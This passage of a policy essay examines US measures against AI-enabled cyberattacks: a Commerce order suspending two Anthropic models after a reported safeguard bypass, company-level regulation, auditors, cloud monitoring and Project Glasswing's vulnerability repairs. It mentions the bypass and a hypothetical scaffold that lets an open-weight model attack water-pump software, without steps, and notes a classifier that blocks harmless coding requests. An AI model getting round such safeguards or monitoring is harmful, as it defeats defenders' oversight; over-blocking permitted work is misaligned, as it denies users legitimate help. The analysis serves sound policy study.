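For this purpose, a foreign person is anyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated abroad. Anthropic could have blocked most users outside the country by their internet addresses, which give a rough location, but it could not have used an address to determine the citizenship of an engineer in Chicago. Many people also reach a model through another company's software, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points to internal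 tools and automated agents that call it without anyone logging in. Anthropic may see only the company's account, so the company would have to check its own staff. After the 2009 opinion, few providers had reason to build a system for such checks.

The second letter avoided the problem for Mythos 5. Lutnick approved whole organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic had to check only which organisation a customer belonged to. That is feasible for about a hundred institutions, but hardly for a public product. According to a sponsored post published by ISACA, an association for IT professionals, Anthropic changed its privacy terms a few days after the order so that it could ask users for proof of identity. Passport checks would make a future order easier to apply selectively, but they would require collecting identity documents from many people who had done nothing wrong.

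The shutdown hurt lawful users. Security teams, including the selected defenders to whom Anthropic had made Mythos 5 available, lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Axios reports that the loss also weakened American allies' cyber capabilities. Rozenshtein adds that barring foreign employees could have excluded some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

No one seems to have estimated the damage. For ordinary businesses it may have been modest, because Fable 5 was three days old and they could go back to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's remark about a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" refers to how many people could use it, not how many had come to rely on it.

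Some of the order's drawbacks remained after it ended. To satisfy the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. Anthropic says the classifier stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. But it also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and those requests then go to Opus 4.8.

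### What stayed available

Anthropic tested other models and found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. The order covered none of these models, and the US government had no way to switch off Kimi.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in this result. The tests also cover only what Amazon reported, and someone might have taken the same bypass further. However, Anthropic states that the government's testers at CAISI found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

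The case for restricting Mythos 5 was stronger, because it had fewer safeguards and, according to Anthropic, no other model could match it at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. But only selected partners had access to it. If one of them did have close links to China, ending that partner's access would have dealt with the risk with much less disruption.

It is unknown whether the order denied anything to an adversary. Neither the government nor the press has reported that a foreign military user lost access or that the order prevented an attack. If Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as American agencies later alleged, it must have collected the model's answers in the three days before the shutdown or after 1 July, so the order may have hindered it slightly.

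Even a permanent order would have been effective for only a limited time, because the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, released about five months later, roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's cyber tests.

### Emergency measure or punishment

Speed is the best argument for the order. Lutnick's letter took effect the same evening, while a normal regulation would have taken months, which would have been too slow if a public model was letting strangers carry out serious cyberattacks. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. The talks also led to a stronger safeguard, and a Commerce spokesman stressed that they had produced the partial release in only two weeks. But the government has never shown that there was an emergency. It published no tests, and weaker models could reproduce the findings that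 supposedly prompted the order.

Some observers saw the June order as the government punishing a critic. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and in February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Hegseth welcomed the order as further proof that dropping Anthropic had been right. Rozenshtein also cites reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities.

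The courts have since split over the Pentagon's measures. A federal judge in California ruled against them in August, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). An appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation in September, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports. Both cases concerned the Pentagon's actions, so they do not show why Commerce acted.

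Two facts count against retaliation as the whole explanation. The warning came from Amazon, which stood to lose money on its investment in Anthropic. And on 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners at the government's request, so officials were worried about more than one company. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, while Anthropic got an order backed by criminal penalties three days after its launch. It's hard to say how much of that difference was due to politics and how much was due to timing.

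The objection to the method holds whatever the motive was. Anthropic could not have known beforehand what would trigger an order, and other developers still can't. Spencer Fane notes that the final letter gives no criteria for reimposing the licence requirement and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had a client to defend, but nothing made public about the letter contradicts its account.

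Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a process could include an emergency power if the government had to produce its evidence soon after using it. The government never had to produce its evidence for the June order, because the company negotiated its way out of the order and the lawsuit lapsed.

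### What has followed

An executive order of 2 June had already told officials to design a voluntary framework by 1 August. Under it, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The executive order also disclaims any mandatory licensing, which seems inconsistent with the letter Lutnick signed ten days later.

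Officials reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress (2026). Developers may know what it contains, but their customers and foreign governments do not. Nothing published since appears to cover when Commerce will restrict access to a model or how a company can get a restriction lifted.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models of concern in a temporary category of the control list, as it did with geospatial software in 2020. BIS would then have to publish the technical features that make a model subject to control, and every developer could check its own models against them.

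Anthropic is working on a narrower standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose to score each bypass by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Based on Anthropic's test results, the bypass behind the June order would score low on the first criterion. But companies would score their own products, and the government has not said it would accept the scores.

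## Measures aimed at companies, deployed systems and defence

The June order dealt with two models on one company's servers. Other proposals would place duties on a whole company, on the businesses that build products around models or rent out chips, or on the people who would have to defend themselves. These proposals all try to address capability that a count of training operations does not capture.

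### Rules triggered by a company's spending

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes that spending should determine which AI developers a law covers. Its sample text applies to anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only illustrative.

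A covered company would have duties for all its risky activities, including some that have little to do with any particular model, such as guarding algorithmic secrets, watching for staff who might sabotage safety systems, and using AI internally. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with American financial regulation, in which regulators supervise the bank itself because a failure inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

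Their approach also avoids having to decide what counts as a new model when developers constantly fine-tune, combine and scaffold the models they already have. A developer would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found, and would report big decisions in between. A developer that ran hundreds of small models together as one powerful system would still be covered, even if each model were far below a compute threshold. Spending also includes the experiments and synthetic data that made up most of the research computing costs Denain and Wu examined.

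A company might try to stay under a spending threshold by splitting its budget, for example by spending $1.5 billion through two subsidiaries at $750 million each. Banking and labour law already have tests for treating companies under common control as one, and Ball and Ramakrishnan expect such tricks to be obvious in an industry with so few large developers.

Small firms are a bigger gap. A company of ten people that builds a strong scaffold around someone else's model will spend far less than $1 billion. Even if it spent that much, the law might not apply, because the sample text covers work intended "to develop or train" models, and writing a scaffold is arguably neither. An American law would also be hard to enforce against a Chinese developer with no American business, and people could still download that developer's weights.

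Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach may be inadequate if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and they admit to having no very good answer for such models. They still think the approach would be necessary, because the leading companies will create some risks that nobody else does. They also suggest a compromise in which a compute threshold brings a company under the law, but the law's duties cover the whole business. California's SB 53 already partly follows this model, combining a compute threshold with a revenue test and requiring a company-wide safety framework.

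### Auditors and embedded evaluators

In September 2026 the United States moved towards supervising AI companies without passing a law. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI made voluntary commitments by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). "Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Reuters reports that they must also form internal safety teams by the end of December. It is too early to judge the audits, but their value will depend heavily on the control standards, because an auditor who only checks whether a company followed its own rules cannot find that those rules are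 too weak.

In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argues that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, and that no external standard stopped them.

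The White House is considering making the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. A Lawfare article describes one possible form, a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would have the force of law for all frontier developers. A company could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body to be captured by the industry or to stifle it.

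Some companies have also let evaluators work inside them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but cannot veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication.

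Embedded evaluators may see a model while the company is still improving it or using it only internally. That partly addresses Ord's worry that a developer could greatly improve its best model before anyone outside knew. But the evaluators work by agreement with the company, and neither they nor the accord's auditors will examine Moonshot or Z.ai, whose open-weight models are among the strongest.

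### Rules for systems, agents and cloud providers

Goemans and colleagues propose several measures for gains that come from outside the model. The table lists the main ones and the most obvious gap in each.

| Measure | What would trigger it | Who would act | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing against an attacker's likely resources | A planned release | Model developer | Scaffolds nobody thought of trying |
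| Monitoring after release | A new technique or signs of misuse | Model developer, with outside help | Weights people have already downloaded |
| System rules | A product far more capable than the model inside it | The product's provider | Free code with no company behind it |
| Agent rules | Agents that act without supervision | Developers and operators of agents | Operators who ignore the rules |
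| Cloud monitoring | Suspicious content or unusual computing use | Cloud provider | Chips the user owns |

Since developers cannot test every possible scaffold, Goemans and colleagues suggest asking what a person or group with given resources could get a model to do in a given time. The result depends heavily on the budget. GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox cost about $1,000 each, so a tester who allowed $100 an attempt might have reported that the model could not carry them out. A developer might test separately for a lone amateur with a week and a criminal group with a million dollars and six months. Goemans and colleagues doubt that even this would anticipate everything others might achieve.

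Monitoring after release is meant to catch what tests before release miss. The developer watches benchmark leaderboards, research papers and code-sharing sites for new techniques, then retests its existing models. It can also exchange information about attackers with other companies. If the results are bad, the developer of a closed model can strengthen its safeguards the same day, while the publisher of an open-weight model can only warn people.

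System rules would apply to a company whose product is much more capable than the model it uses, such as an unusually good coding assistant. The company would have to test the product and add safeguards, much as model developers do now. Most products do not advance the frontier, and Goemans and colleagues see little point in burdening a language-learning app with these duties. Regulators would have difficulty finding the few products that do advance it among a huge number that don't, and they can hardly ask every provider to prove that its scaffold does not make the model much more capable.

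Rules for AI agents would limit what an agent can reach, give each agent an identifier, and set protocols for how agents communicate. They would help investigators trace an accident, or collusion between two companies' agents. An attacker would run an agent without an identifier, so other services would have to refuse to deal with unidentified agents.

Cloud monitoring could reach people who run open-weight models on rented chips, whom none of the other rules reaches well. A cloud company that hosts the model itself could use a classifier to look for signs of misuse, such as pathogen development, and keep logs only when the classifier found some. It could also watch for sudden increases in inference. Goemans and colleagues think the two signals work best together. A suspicious request combined with a jump in computing use might justify inspecting particular logs, unless a verified customer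 had a legitimate reason for both.

They acknowledge several obstacles. Critics have called identity checks on cloud customers incompatible with privacy rules, and contracts often promise confidentiality. A company that only rents out hardware cannot see what its customers compute. Inspecting those computations without exposing customer data might require advances in confidential computing, which protects data while a chip processes it. Misuse may require too little inference to stand out from ordinary work. Goemans and colleagues question whether monitoring at the necessary scale would be legal or commercially viable.

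They also see drawbacks in company-level rules, since licensing can favour established companies and internal oversight can become a formality. They acknowledge the objection that introducing so many schemes early would spread resources thinly and produce inconsistent rules, but reply that waiting for model-level rules to fail would leave governments unprepared. That is a good reason to study and trial these measures, but a weaker one for imposing them now, because nobody has shown that cloud monitoring can distinguish an attacker from a security company.

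### Adaptation buffers

Since none of these rules can reliably stop a capability from spreading, some researchers would rather use the time before it spreads to adapt. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this time an "adaptation buffer". It begins when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, and ends when models that can do it become widely available.

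Toner argues that preventing terrorists from gaining a particular ability, such as engineering smallpox in a garage, gets harder as the cost of gaining it falls. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less uranium each year. Inspectors would start by monitoring enrichment plants and end up monitoring anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

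Nuclear controls have been difficult enough without that problem. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, they have taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and were somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium.

Companies can lengthen a buffer by keeping new models private for a while, which delays the spread of a capability. Toner supports this. Researchers can also lengthen it by recognising the danger earlier, for instance by testing how much a model helps a novice with a biological task. Toner thought the buffer had already begun for help with making known pathogens, since OpenAI had described its models as close to providing such help.

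*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) offers a framework for deciding how to use the time. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. A society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For an attack on a hospital's computers, criminal penalties might deter the attacker, a software update might block the attack, and backups would let the hospital recover its records. The paper defines resilience as the capacity to keep making such adjustments, and it presents adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves.

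### What Project Glasswing repaired

Project Glasswing is the best test so far of whether defenders can use such a buffer. Anthropic started it in April 2026 by giving Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. In June it began expanding the project to roughly 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). It also gave a small group access to the successor, Mythos 5, though the Commerce Department's order interrupted that access for about two weeks. If the buffer ended with GLM-5.3 in September, as Fasano and colleagues' account implies, it lasted about five months.

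Anthropic said in October that the project had uncovered at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports. Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software had found another 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the combined total were rated critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the real impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey.

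The evidence on repairs is much less complete. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May. In three weeks, customers using the weaker Opus 4.7 in a separate security product patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code. No comparable total seems to exist for the Glasswing partners, so outsiders cannot tell how many of the 129,000 flaws remain unfixed.

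Patching went far more slowly for open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 flaws that it rated high or critical in severity, and they had patched 75. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

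More time did not help much. Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings listed 202 fixes on 8 September, about when the buffer ended, and 217 on 2 November, while the number of findings rose by nearly 12,000 to 37,966. These figures come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which calls the result a "staggering failure".

That verdict is too harsh, at least for the project as a whole. The ledger appears to leave out partners' own code, and Mozilla alone fixed more flaws than the ledger lists. Most of the 37,966 findings were also unverified, and 217 fixes is about 4% of the 5,500 verified ones. Even that share may be too low. Garrity (2026) noticed in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches in September, though that would still be under 8% of the verified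 findings.

Some of the findings may not have deserved a quick repair. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as minor and had yet to assess nine. VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of 442 published vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, which it takes as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. The low count could equally mean that some repairs came in time, and it cannot include attacks that nobody noticed.

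Security expert Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding the details and asking for trust. Anthropic replies in its progress report that publishing a flaw before users have the patch would put them at risk. The convention is to wait 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch. The risk to users is a fair reason to keep individual flaws secret, but it would not prevent partners from publishing how many they had repaired.

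From August, Anthropic let more customers have Mythos 5 scan their code without giving them direct access to the model, and it committed $35 million in credits to open-source security, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026). In October it introduced three levels of access for vetted security teams. In one test of 50 cyber tasks, its safeguards blocked Opus 5.5 on all 50 for ordinary users, on 46 for teams with the basic defensive access, and on none for approved penetration testers. These access levels keep the strongest tools from unvetted users only until an open-weight model can do the same work.

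### Whether defence can keep up

Patching software takes longer than downloading a model's weights, which people can do in hours. Someone has to confirm the flaw, then write and test a patch, and every user has to install it. The patch can even help attackers, because a model can turn it into an exploit, as GLM-5.3 did with Firefox's fixes. Finding flaws faster without fixing them faster may therefore leave users less safe for a time, and Anthropic warns of a risky interim period.

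Defenders have some advantages. A patch is also a file, and one good patch can protect every user who installs it. Companies can shorten the slow steps in patching, as Oracle has done by moving to monthly patches for critical flaws (The Hacker News, 2026). Organisations can also use protections that don't depend on a particular patch, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login. Glasswing suggests that, at least in open-source software, money and labour for maintainers would now do more good than another scanner.

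Timing is a worse problem for biological defence, because a new vaccine or antiviral drug can take years to develop and a lead of a few months over open-weight models would hardly matter. Toner responds that work should begin before the dangerous model exists and focus on measures that work against many diseases, such as stockpiles of protective equipment, disease monitoring and broad-spectrum antivirals.

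Governments can also control physical materials. Goemans and colleagues cite the US AI Action Plan, which requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The requirement does not cover privately funded buyers. These measures would be worthwhile even without AI, but they do not make a five-month buffer long enough. The case for withholding a dangerous model is therefore stronger in biology than in cybersecurity.

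A company that wants to release a model, or a government that wants to avoid a fight with industry, can also use adaptation as an excuse, saying that society will adapt and leaving the work to others. Toner anticipates this and writes that anyone who concludes "we can all relax" has misunderstood. Adaptation needs several large projects at once, and might still fail if AI advances very quickly.

Urging people to hurry won't stop anyone from using the argument as an excuse. A stricter version would name the repairs needed before a release and publish how many were finished. Glasswing did well by the number of flaws found, and a company could easily have counted those without counting the repairs.

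### A free scaffold for an open-weight model

Suppose three programmers post a free scaffold online in March 2027. With it, an open-weight model published the previous November can break into the software that controls water pumps, which the model could not do alone.

The best chance to prevent this came before the developer released the model's weights in November, because no audit could recall them afterwards. The developer could have tested what a few programmers with a small budget might get the model to do, and kept the weights private if they got too far. Embedded evaluators might have pressed for such a test, but only if the developer had let them in.

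In March, a spending trigger does not cover the programmers because they have spent almost nothing. Rules on deployed systems probably don't cover them either, since the programmers offer no product and have no customers. American export controls exempt the scaffold because it is published code.

A developer or government institute that monitors code-sharing sites could test the scaffold, confirm the danger and warn the water companies within days. The site may remove the code, but people will still have copies. Companies with closed models can block requests that look like the scaffold's. If another firm starts selling the scaffold as a security tool, rules for deployed systems could require the firm to test the product and check its customers.

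Over the next few weeks, a cloud company might catch an attacker who uses its hosted copy of the model. It would probably miss one who runs a private copy on rented chips, and 19 H100s are enough for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. If attackers have their own chips, no cloud provider is involved that could notice them.

How long the water companies are exposed depends on when they learn of the flaws. If they first hear in March, the software's makers might need two weeks to write a patch and the water companies another four to install it, leaving them exposed for six weeks. If a closed model had shown the same skill in September and its developer had warned them then, they would have had six months' notice and could have had the patch in place before the scaffold appeared.

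But perhaps no model had shown the skill before. Toner says the strategy could fail this way if a new technique suddenly makes existing models much better at hacking. The water companies would then have no buffer and would have to rely on precautions that work against undiscovered flaws, such as keeping the control systems off the internet and training staff to run the pumps by hand.
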